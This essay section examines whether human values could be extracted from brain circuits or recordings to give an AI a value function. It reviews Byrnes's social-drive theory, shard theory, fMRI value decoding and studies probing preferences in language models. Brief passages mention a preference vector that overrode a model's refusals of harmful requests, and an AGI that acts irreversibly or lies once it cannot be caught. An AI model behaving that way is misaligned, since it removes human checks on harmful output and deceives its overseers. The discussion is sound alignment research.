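If Byrnes is right, the innate circuits are by far the easiest target to understand. He thinks there are dozens of innate drives, each a fairly simple function from inputs to outputs. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he gives the example of a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that becomes active when an animal is underfed. These neurons produce hunger, make food rewarding, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. It is easy to see what they do and why, which is rarely true of a patch of cortex. He adds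 that rodent studies show groups of hypothalamic neurons triggering innate social reactions, and he expects similar circuits to underlie drives such as the wish to be liked.

The idea of starting from emotional circuits that people share with other mammals is older. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) considers such circuits, including one for caring that involves the ventromedial hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin. It suggests that an AI's initial goals could be much simpler than one would expect from the complexity of human society.

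Nobody has identified the human circuits for sympathy or fairness, and Byrnes concedes that they may be "a frightfully complicated mess". His impression is that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how brains learn from rewards and almost none on what makes the brain issue a reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises his division of the brain as a remarkable synthesis, but Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has carefully checked his neuroscience, and that if it is wrong he would abandon the rest of the programme too.

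### How an innate circuit might produce sympathy

Byrnes proposed a circuit for compassion and spite in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and worked out some of its consequences in *Social drives 1* (2025). The circuit has an innate setting for whether another person is a friend or an enemy, and its effects also depend on whether that person is thinking about you. You get what he calls Sympathy Reward when a friend seems happy, and Approval Reward when a friend seems to think well of you. With enemies the effects reverse, so you enjoy their misery and like picking fights with them.

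A rough formula for the sympathy part of his description would be

$$r = p \times f \times a \times w$$

where $p$ is 1 if Ines is thinking of someone as a person and 0 if she isn't, $f$ is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, $a$ is how important the person seems to her, and $w$ is how well he seems to be doing. Suppose the cyclist's state is −6, his importance is 0.5, and Ines instinctively treats him as a friend. Her reward is then 1 × 1 × 0.5 × (−6) = −3. If she helps until he is no longer suffering, $w$ rises to 0 and so does her reward.

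However, she can also get to 0 by looking away, which makes $p$ zero. If she decides that he is the person who nearly ran her over last week, $f$ becomes −1 and his pain is worth +3 to her. Or she can tell herself that he is only winded, which raises $w$ but doesn't help his wrist. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things. He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever keeps paying attention to a suffering friend, and suggests that this is partly because people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. So an AI with a faithful copy of this circuit would have a motive to ignore people as well as to help them.

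Some evidence suggests that sympathy begins early. A cover story on compassion from the Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils, which indicate attention, shrank both when the infants helped someone and when they saw someone else help. This suggests that the infants cared about the person getting help, and not just about being the helper. But pupil size isn't a direct measure of reward, and infants have already had time to learn from their caregivers. In Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert traces caring back to parents who had to notice and respond to their young's distress. The mechanisms behind this parental care later came to support other social behaviour, and people now care for friends and even strangers. This is a plausible origin for the circuit, but it doesn't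 explain how the circuit works.

The circuit also has to respond to thoughts. Byrnes argues that genes can specify a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that Ines knows is behind the sofa. If only the visible spider produced a negative reward, she could feel better by closing her eyes. He therefore proposes that a predictor sits between the cortex and the reward circuit. It learns from occasions when the spider is visible, and can then trigger the circuit when she only believes the spider is there. A similar mechanism would let her feel for a friend who isn't in the room.

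This makes the innate circuits a less self-contained target than they seem. A copy of only the parts that genes specify might react to the cyclist's cry, but it wouldn't react to one line of news about a flood until the machine's own predictor had learned to link the news to something those parts respond to. Nor could it judge a medicine that stops ageing, because the hypothalamus contains no concept of medicine. The copy would be a reward function rather than the evaluator that extraction is supposed to deliver, so the machine would still have to learn most of what it valued.

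### What copied instincts would need from an upbringing

In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes contrasts two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of problems people can. The designers of a "controlled AGI" decide more or less directly what it should try to do. A "social-instinct AGI" has human-like innate drives, and its designers wouldn't need to know its exact goals. They would rely on understanding the process that produced those goals, which Byrnes simplifies to suitable instincts plus suitable life experience.

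Neither the innate circuits nor the learned values are enough alone. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving families, but the animals still lacked human instincts, and some of them maimed people. Feral children and the children of Romania's orphanages had human instincts, but they didn't develop normally without a normal upbringing. Smaller differences in upbringing matter too, since people from different cultures and religions disagree about what makes a good life. If Ines had grown up among slave owners, the same sympathy circuit might have left her indifferent to the pain of slaves.

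Byrnes guesses that raising a social-instinct AGI in a loving human family would probably work, though he doubts that it's necessary. Its childhood may matter less than one would think, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning afterwards. Over time it might settle into whatever behaviour suited its innate drives and its environment, as grown children often do once they live far from their parents. But an AGI can act irreversibly or rewrite its own code before it has had time to unlearn bad habits from its childhood.

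Designers can't simply predict the machine's behaviour by looking at people, because it won't be human in every relevant way. It may have no human body or community and ten times as many virtual neurons, and Byrnes thinks a realistic hope is to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises a similar concern about more complete copies. Even an emulated human brain might become less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities would be so different, and a machine merely inspired by the brain might also lack some of the brain's safeguards.

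In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward would do in a powerful AGI. He expects an AGI with only Sympathy Reward to make people feel good by any means available, such as keeping everyone permanently on heroin. It would give Ines the pill that feels like dinner whether or not she wanted it. Approval Reward counteracts this in humans by making them take pride in being honest and respecting what others want. He would leave out the rewards for hurting enemies and picking fights.

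Two of Byrnes's remaining worries concern strangers. The first is that the AGI might care about the wrong things. People seem to recognise each other partly through innate responses to faces, voices and ways of walking, and these responses can lead them to be cruel to other humans or to care about teddy bears. A machine that learned from different experiences might make mistakes that almost no human would. The second worry is that people may be honest partly because someone might catch them lying, and an AGI too powerful to be caught would lack that restraint. Byrnes argues both sides. His best counterexample is that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they expect to influence by lying. This shows that pride can motivate people without a real audience, but not that it would continue to do so for decades.

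At this point Byrnes is designing a reward function using ideas from the brain, and he says that nobody should slavishly copy human instincts. This may be a sensible way to build an AI, but it hardly extracts Ines's values. Her reward circuits are probably much like her neighbours', and the AI would learn the rest of its values from its own experience.

### What Ines's rewards have taught her

Copying the values Ines has already learned would remove the need for a new upbringing to instil them. But it would mean copying part of the learning subsystem, which has billions or trillions of adjustable connections. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* attributes the useful behaviour of the adult brain largely to this subsystem, but according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Byrnes thinks its structure and function in adults are far too complex to understand directly. In a comment on theories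 of social status, *I don't think that theory explains quite as much*, he describes its contents as a huge number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", and Ines's concern for strangers would be somewhere among them.

People also disagree about what form this concern takes. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, describes values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile produces a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely when the friend is around, and after enough repetitions the person has a "friendship-shard".

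Ines's concern for strangers might have started when she was five and lent her coat to a crying girl at school. The girl stopped crying, which slightly reinforced whatever Ines had been thinking. Later experiences extended her concern to people on the street and then to people in the news. This process need not produce a consistent ranking of outcomes. The shard that makes her stop for the cyclist might be inactive when she chooses a pension fund, even if the fund does strangers more harm than the cyclist suffered.

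Pope had suggested an earlier version in a discussion titled *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*. He argued that even people with identical reward circuits would end up with very different values, because they would have been rewarded for different strategies. He also thought that people's established values tend to make them resist changes to those values. Someone who learned as a child not to steal may later be attracted to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most wellbeing, even if that means robbing a bank. She might reject the new theory, use it only when deciding what to give to charity, or adopt a version with a rule against theft. An extractor would have to copy both a person's values and the way she resolves such conflicts between them.

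Learned values may not be stored as separate pieces, either. Pope says the brain builds a new configuration of circuits for each input, so a value is more like a range of configurations that the brain tends to produce. A single recording of Ines's brain would capture only one of those configurations.

The learned values that Sotala (2016) describes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* are easier to copy. He suggests that human values are concepts that cover situations in which people have received rewards. Each concept carries a positive or negative feeling that changes with context, and this feeling encodes at least part of the brain's value function. So Ines's concept of a stranger in pain would feel bad, and anything she recognized as an instance of it would take on some of that feeling. Sotala compares this with an AI that DeepMind trained on Atari games, which represented two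 screens as similar if they had about the same value, even when they looked quite different.

Several findings fit this account. In one survey, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after accounting for their general worldview. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they lack salt they start wanting it before they have tasted it in that state. A stored value that changed only through trial and error couldn't change before that taste. Feelings can also spread backwards from an event to whatever leads to it, as value does in a learned value function. For example, someone who fears snakes turns down trips to the zoo and then starts to dread being invited. But these are findings about behaviour, and Sotala acknowledges that he hadn't considered the neuroscience in depth and that the brain may have several learning mechanisms.

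He proposes that an AI identify what Ines finds rewarding, map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. If the map doesn't cover a case, the AI would estimate how rewarding she would find life under those conditions and infer what she would come to value. This could help with new technology. For example, American law once gave landowners everything above their land, which would have let them block every aeroplane. A record of their preferences would show only that they wanted unlimited ownership, while a record of their reasons might show that flights high overhead took away little that they cared about.

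The same method works less well for the medicine that stops ageing. Ines has feelings about death, fairness and crowded cities, but the map doesn't show how much each should count. And if she would come to enjoy almost any world after living in it for a while, an AI that relied on predictions of her later rewards would approve of almost anything.

### Values that people hold in words

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, suggests that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn by listening, reading and predicting what others will say. He acknowledges that this account is speculative. In his view, innate rewards strongly influence people when they are hungry or in danger. But most people in rich countries have enough food and shelter most of the time, so much of what they do comes from asking what they *should* do, and they take the answer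 from their culture.

On this account, Ines first learned that people call helping strangers good, and this idea began to guide her because she already associated "good" with reward. The cortex can also influence the reward system. It can suppress fear of a snake in a photograph, and might similarly make an abstract idea such as fairness rewarding. Feelings then spread between concepts that people often mention together. If a political party keeps talking about strangers alongside crime, Ines may start to feel uneasy about strangers without having met a criminal.

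If he is right, an AI could learn most of these concepts from text, so nobody would have to extract them from a brain. But an AI could learn what people value without coming to value it itself. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone without social instincts watching Ahmed queue for ice cream. She learns that people who queue get ice cream, and may learn a good deal about what Ahmed wants, but this doesn't make her care whether he gets any.

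The values a person endorses can differ from those that currently drive their behaviour. In the discussion where Pope presented his early theory, Byrnes asked whether "human values" meant everything people want or what they would say their deepest values were. He described two brothers who are addicted to cigarettes and want to quit. One succeeds and the other smokes all his life. Their actions suggest opposite values, even though both would say they value quitting. An AI that copied the second brother's learned value function might keep buying him cigarettes, while one that copied the values he endorsed would help him stop.

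In the cases of the cyclist and the flood, copying what Ines endorses would mean copying her belief that people should prevent suffering when doing so takes little sacrifice. The belief fits in one sentence that anyone can read. An AI that acted on it wouldn't look away from the cyclist, and would remember the flood after the news coverage ended. It might also conclude that Ines should give €500 a month, since she could afford it. She might agree, or she might decide that "little sacrifice" had never meant that much. The AI couldn't tell from the sentence which she would do, because the sentence's meaning depends on how she would react to cases she hasn't considered.

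In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains such reactions by saying that people try out thoughts and notice which feel right, largely because of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If so, what Ines endorses depends on her learned values, which depend on her innate drives. Sotala adds that the order in which she settles dilemmas can matter, because settling one may weaken the intuition that lost, and this can change how she settles the next. Lukas Gloor, who also took part in the discussion with Pope and Byrnes, says that whether a longing for adventure counts as a bias or a fundamental value depends on a person's other motives and on how they see themselves. A brain scan could show what Ines felt on Monday, but not which of those feelings she would later disown, unless someone could also work out how her reflection would go.

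### What would settle the disagreement?

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. Byrnes agrees that people learn their particular desires, and shard theory needs some initial source of reward. They differ on how much learned values continue to depend on the innate circuits. According to *Social drives 1*, the brain soon unlearns any desire that doesn't reflect a real pattern in the rewards a person receives. Pope's self-protecting values should last longer. Sotala also allows that some values become intrinsic, so that people keep them after the original source of reward has gone.

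Researchers could in principle test this in rodents that have learned to help a companion in distress. They would first have to find the innate circuit that made helping rewarding, and nobody has found the human version. If they then switched the circuit off, Byrnes's account predicts that the animals would gradually help less over repeated encounters. If the animals kept helping for months, that would favour Pope and Sotala. A sudden stop would be harder to interpret, because the animals might need the circuit to perform the behaviour as well as to find it rewarding. People who lose the same circuit through illness could provide evidence about endorsed values, because researchers could ask whether they still believed in helping strangers and check whether they still gave money.

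Sociopaths are Byrnes's main evidence that language isn't enough to make people care about a value. They can correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but they aren't motivated by the answers. This counts against any theory in which learning the concept of honour automatically makes people care about it. It is less of a problem for Millidge, who also thinks the concept has to become connected to reward. Byrnes relies partly on having known a couple of sociopaths well, and sociopaths' brains may differ in the learning subsystem as well as in the innate circuits. It would be more informative to measure the innate circuits early in life and see whether they predicted later callousness among children with similar upbringings.

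Culture also seems to shape values in ways that the innate account doesn't yet explain. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes's essay on Approval Reward, a reader pointed out that a wish for approval can keep people enforcing a norm but can't have started it. Sympathy might explain the first punishments for hurting someone, but not for wearing the wrong clothes. Byrnes suggested that social patterns may first arise for non-social reasons. That might be true, but then learning has to explain more of what people value.

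Language models may look like evidence for Millidge, because they have no hypothalamus and often write as if they cared about people. Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 2* that they mostly produce what a human would write in the same situation, and that the brain has no equivalent way of turning observations directly into behaviour. When people imitate someone, he says, it's because they want to. A better test would be an agent that learned human concepts from text but learned how to act only from rewards unrelated to kindness. If it helped strangers even when that reduced its reward, that would suggest that concepts can motivate behaviour by themselves. Byrnes would expect it to understand why a stranger needed help but not to help.

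The rodent experiment matters most for extraction. If learned concern fades once the innate rewards stop, an AI that used Ines's value function and kept learning would also need her reward circuits, or it would gradually stop caring about strangers. Its designers could prevent that by freezing the value function on the day of the scan, but then the AI would never learn to care about anyone Ines didn't already care about.

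## How well can a brain's evaluations be read and understood?

Freezing Ines's value function on the day of the scan assumes that a scan could capture it. People use "reading the brain" to mean three different things. Recording means measuring activity, such as how fast each of a thousand cells fires while Ines thinks about dinner. Decoding means finding a formula that turns those measurements into the variable we want, so that it gives 8 for this recording. Understanding means knowing how the cells produce that 8 well enough to extract the process and run it elsewhere. Only understanding gives someone extracting a value function the legibility that AprilSR hoped for.

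*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a similar standard, under which someone understands a brain region when she can describe its inputs, its outputs and what happens between them so accurately that an artificial component could replace it. An extracted evaluator would be such a component, but it would also have to work outside Ines's head.

### A brain with nothing hidden

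Many neuroscientists hope that understanding will follow once they have enough data. Jonas and Kording tested this on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced every connection, and built a simulation with 3,510 switching transistors that was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They could see the state of every transistor at every moment, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and could interfere with any transistor.

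"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" began with the equivalent of brain damage. It jammed each transistor of a simulated chip in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each of three video games still drew its first picture. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any of another 1,565 made no difference. But 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game happened to need while it was starting up. A fourth game would probably have needed a different set. A neuroscientist who found cells like these in an animal might wrongly think they were dedicated to one behavior.

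Next they looked for tuning, the kind of relationship researchers use to identify value cells in monkeys. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike" and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors followed the brightness closely. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they showed had no direct role in setting the brightness, and they suspected that transistor activity and brightness both varied with the stage of the game. A cell whose firing follows the worth of juice could mislead researchers in the same way, and researchers have no circuit diagram of the brain to check it against.

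Other standard methods gave similarly mixed results. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these were side effects of the computation. A method for detecting influence between parts correctly showed that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where results build up, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, one followed the chip's clock and another its switching between reading and writing memory.

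These last two results are successful decoding. Still, nobody could have worked out from them what engineering students learn about the chip, that it repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, identifies the operation required and carries it out. The analyses also didn't show that the chip contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The test was easier than neuroscience in most ways. The chip behaves the same way every time, while neurons are noisy, and a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. But the chip was also an awkward subject, because a processor is a general-purpose machine. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program it reads from memory, so jamming transistors could not have located them. What Ines has learned to value is presumably stored in her brain's own connections. The games were also only starting up, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording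 accept that experiments isolating one operation at a time would have revealed more, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known to expect them. Neuroscientists who study value have a theory of what they are looking for, and they can change the worth of a juice while keeping nearly everything else the same.

The replies mostly extended the problem. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering and uses it to question whether examining a processor is the best way to find out what governs its behaviour. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. Jonas and Kording could say exactly what their methods had missed because engineers had designed the chip in parts. If brains didn't evolve in parts like these, there may be no short description of how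 Ines evaluates an outcome, however good the methods become.

### Decoding value from a human brain

Decoding demands much less than this. Most human studies use functional MRI, which divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. A typical decoder estimates a value from a weighted sum of their activity:

$$\hat{v} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

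Here $x_1$ is the activity of the first voxel, $w_1$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers choose the weights that best reproduce the values a person has already given. With more voxels than trials, some set of weights will fit almost any data, so researchers have to test the decoder on trials they didn't use to choose the weights.

A harder test is whether the decoder works on a different kind of choice. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* describes such a test with 14 people, who valued both single items and bundles of items. The researchers trained decoders on prefrontal activity from one kind of trial, then tested them on new trials of both kinds. If a decoder trained on single items also predicts the value of bundles, the region probably represents both in the same way. If it works only for single items, anyone extracting values would have to find a second code for bundles,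 and perhaps a third for other kinds of choice, such as those about medicines that stop ageing.

A low *p*-value is evidence that a signal exists, but the signal can still be very weak. *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort* (2022) examined choices about making an effort for oneself or for someone else, and tested whether brain activity differed more between choices that differed more in value. It did in two regions towards the front of the brain, with *p*-values below 0.001, but the average rank correlations were only 0.047 to 0.073, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.073 means that the activity put about 54% of comparisons in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. This method compares whole patterns of activity, so a decoder that gave more weight to the informative voxels might do better.

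Researchers often simplify the task by sorting values into a few levels. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (2024) used four levels and tried to identify the level of each trial. Even a perfect result would not let Ines's evaluator distinguish a good dinner from an excellent one if both were in the top level. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (2019) used only two levels, high and low. Its classifiers succeeded in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is higher up than the ventromedial region. They did so in two different tasks, whether people were choosing for themselves or for someone else. They failed in the ventromedial region, which was the best candidate from the pooled brain scans.

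The ventromedial region may still contain the information despite that failure, because opposite responses from cells within a voxel may cancel out. The successful classifiers also detected *relative* value, so they may reflect the result of a comparison, as with the monkey cells whose response to a juice depended on the alternative.

Weights are also hard to transfer between people. Each person's cortex learns its own patterns, so weights that work for Ines's voxels can't simply be applied to her neighbour's. In the study with four levels, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for each participant. Working person by person would be fine if Ines were the only donor and had time for many hours of scanning, but it would be a problem for anyone who hoped to develop the method on volunteers and then use it on her once.

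A decoder can also pick up salience, the brain's response to important events whether good or bad, which made some areas in the pooled brain scans hard to interpret. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) defines salience as the squared distance of a pleasantness rating from the neutral point, 5. Among pleasant things, salience therefore rises with pleasantness, from 0 at a rating of 5 to 16 at a rating of 9. But a rating of 1 also has a salience of 16, so a decoder that had picked up salience would score the worst outcome as highly as the best. The study still found signals of value in the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the parietal cortex after controlling for salience. Anyone extracting a value function would need the same control, and would need to include outcomes as bad as any the AI might consider.

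### Why a good decoder still isn't the evaluator

Suppose someone solved all these problems and built a decoder that predicted every rating Ines gave. It would still take brain activity as its input, while an evaluator takes an outcome. The relationship is

$$E(o) = D(B(o))$$

where $o$ is an outcome, $B(o)$ is the activity in Ines's brain when she considers it, and $D$ is the decoder. $B$ includes imagining the outcome, remembering similar ones and working out what matters about them, and the decoder does none of this. Copying $D$ to a computer gives the computer a way to interpret Ines's judgements, but she still has to make them.

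So an AI with only the decoder would have to keep her in the scanner. At ten seconds per plan, a million plans would take almost four months without sleep. Her decoded reactions might still be useful training data, but an AI trained on them would be learning its own approximation of $B$.

The decoder needn't use the same information as Ines, either. If she mostly eats hot food that she likes and cold food that she doesn't, its weights might track temperature instead of how much she likes the food. It would then predict her ratings very well until someone served her a cold dish she liked, such as gazpacho. Testing it on unfamiliar outcomes helps, but nobody can give her the outcomes that matter most for a powerful AI.

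### Looking for values in language models

Artificial neural networks don't have the recording problem. A language model such as GPT-4o consists of weights, numbers set by training, and processes text by calculating further numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model can copy every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and rerun the same input. If decoding led easily to understanding, it should do so in these networks.

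Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. Since the answers sometimes varied, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and fitted these to the answers using

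$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a circular preference like the one about the three flats. Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes, weighted sums like the fMRI decoder, to predict the utilities from the models' activations. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models represent utility and that value systems have emerged in them.

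Their best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This number is less direct than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of lives, and worked out which numbers had equal utility. If $a$ is the same for both countries, one Japanese life is worth $e^{(b_J - b_A)/a}$ American ones, with $b_J$ and $b_A$ as the constants for Japan and America. A gap of 2.3 between the constants gives a rate of ten when $a$ is 1, but so does a gap of 0.23 when $a$ is 0.1. A model that hardly responded to the number of lives could therefore produce a shocking exchange rate from a slight preference between countries. The utilities could still predict most of its choices, so this is a reason to distrust the exchange rate more than the ranking.

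The way researchers ask can also distort a ranking. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of each pair and combined the answers, which prevents this bias from favouring any outcome. But a model that always chose the first option would then appear indifferent between all outcomes, although it might have had no preferences to measure. Larger models had less of this bias, and GPT-4o had almost none.

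Stated amounts test consistency more strictly than choices do. If a model estimates that Ines would pay €30 for dinner at her friend's and €10 for leftovers, it should also estimate that she would pay €20 to exchange the leftovers for the dinner. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested for this kind of agreement and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging a person's preferences, so the result doesn't refute a claim about the models' own. It is more of a warning against skipping the brain and asking a language model to estimate Ines's values.

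A fitted utility function may also have little influence on behavior outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted an average of 94% of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked high with entries written for one it ranked low. The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance.

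Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 77% of the time, so the models could have done better work. The models also responded to some promised outcomes, since entries written when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. The result is therefore hard to explain by insensitive judges or by models ignoring the sponsor.

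This doesn't show that the rankings are meaningless. Ines sometimes stays on the sofa despite her ranking, but her other behaviour supports it, such as regretting the evening afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence of this kind too, since the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. But those questions were about what the model would choose, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's test required work.

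### From a preference vector to a mechanism

To learn whether a model uses an internal representation, researchers have to change that representation and see how the model's behavior changes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this with a probe that predicts which of two tasks a model would rather do. They fitted it to 4,000 tasks for each of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the models' utilities at 0.87 and 0.94. When they tested it on a topic left out of training, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87.

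The gazpacho problem also applies here, since the probe might only detect which kinds of task the model usually prefers. So Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the activations of a different network that only encodes what a text is about. This probe did worse, and the gap between the two widened when Gemma was prompted to play an evil character. By default, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones, but with the evil character it scored them 1.15 points higher. The comparison probe still scored the harmful tasks lower.

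They also used the probe's weights, which they call a preference vector, to change Gemma's choices. Adding the vector to one task's activations and subtracting it from the other's moved the probability of choosing the first task to anywhere from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the direction and strength of the change. A random vector of the same size had no effect. This is far better evidence than any correlation, and better than most of the evidence neuroscientists have for value cells.

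This still falls short of extraction. The same method didn't control Qwen's choices, and Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that tracked preferences, so they don't claim to have found *the* preference vector. The vector also overrode Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, which suggests that it affects more than how Gemma ranks tasks. And the vector is only the $D$ in the formula above, so it can't evaluate a task without the roughly 27 billion weights that turn the task's description into activations.

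The probe read the preferences of whichever character the model was playing, including the evil one, so an accurate reading didn't show which character's preferences were the model's own. People are steadier, but Ines may also judge things differently when she is furious than she does the next morning, and a decoder could read both judgements correctly.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something closer to the brain's reward system. They report "value neurons" that predict how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, and "dopamine neurons" that track changes in this likelihood as the model works, much as $\delta$ does in reinforcement learning. Fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons were enough to make the prediction. Switching off the top 1% of value neurons in single layers of one model reduced its accuracy on mathematics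 problems from 75% to an average of 20%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

"Value" here means the chance of being right. A neuron could track that chance perfectly in a model that was helping someone poison a reservoir, so an AI couldn't use these neurons to decide which outcomes to aim for. The neurons also aren't very good at predicting whether a model will be right. When comparing a question the model would answer correctly with one it wouldn't, they gave the first a higher score about 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for a prediction based on the question's length.

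The switching-off experiment also resembles jamming transistors. Switching off value neurons in the second layer harmed reasoning but hardly affected recall of facts, which suggests these neurons have a particular role. The damage was worst in the fifth layer, where accuracy fell to 1.2%, but Xu and colleagues don't report the same comparison with recall for that layer. A drop that large could mean that switching off those neurons broke something the model needs for almost any task. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and mention that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that just have unusually large activations.

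The dopamine neurons did help with search. When three models generated several possible next steps and kept the one that a probe of these neurons scored highest, they solved an average of 72% of the mathematics problems, against 66% when they picked steps at random. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using an internal evaluator to guide a planner. However, the probe needed the model's activations, so the model had to keep running.

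### What the easier case implies for brains

Researchers can record everything inside a language model, rerun it as often as they like and freely access every part. They can decode its preferences well and sometimes control its choices, but they haven't extracted a part that would judge outcomes by itself. Better brain scanners alone are therefore unlikely to be enough to extract such a part from a brain. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that if the brain learns in anything like the way artificial networks do, the difficulty of understanding those networks suggests that the brain will be hard to understand too.

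Language models may lack a stable evaluator, which weakens the comparison. Training them to predict text gives them practice at describing many people's values, and later training encourages one character among many. If they have no stable evaluator, failing to extract one is weak evidence about Ines. Parts of her brain could also be easier to understand than an artificial network of similar size, because it has different types of cell, known chemical signals and innate circuits in roughly the same places as everyone else's. Finally, most of the work on language models' preferences is much newer than the search for value in the brain, and may improve quickly.

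Other differences make brains harder to read than language models. The parts of a language model pass information through a shared set of activations that researchers can read at any layer, which may be why a simple weighted sum works so well. Researchers have no comparable place to record from in a brain. They also can't ask Ines to compare thousands of outcomes in every possible order, reset her memory between questions, or push her cells towards one answer to see whether she changes her mind.

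Extraction would at least be easier to test on language models before anyone attempted it on a person. Researchers could remove whatever produces one model's preferences, connect it to a different model that makes plans, and check whether the transplanted part still scored unfamiliar outcomes as the original model did. They could also measure what share of the original model's weights they had to transfer. A transplant that worked with 1% of the weights would be very encouraging, but needing 90% would mean copying most of the model to reproduce its evaluations.

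## Could brain recordings train an AI's value function without anyone understanding the brain?

Before anyone can transplant an evaluator, they have to find it. Developers could skip that step by using Ines's brain only as a source of training data. They would show her many outcomes, record her brain's response to each one, and train a model to predict the decoded response from a description of the outcome. If $D(B(o))$ is again the decoded response to an outcome $o$, they would look for the model $\hat{E}$ that minimises

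$$\sum_i \left(\hat{E}(o_i) - D(B(o_i))\right)^2$$

over the outcomes $o_i$ that Ines has seen. The AI could then consult $\hat{E}$ about new outcomes while Ines got on with her life. Nobody would have to know how her brain turns a description of dinner into an 8. AI companies already train models on human ratings without understanding the raters' brains, so in one way this would be a small change to current practice.

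However, $\hat{E}$ would be another large network that nobody fully understood, although researchers could copy it and examine every part. It could also learn to predict the recordings in any way that worked. The plan therefore depends on whether the recordings contain information about Ines's values that her ratings lack, and whether the model learns that information rather than something that usually accompanies it.

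### Inferring what a brain optimises

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, considers three ways to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces. Developers could then train an AI on the same functions without copying any neurons, because a loss function doesn't depend on hardware.

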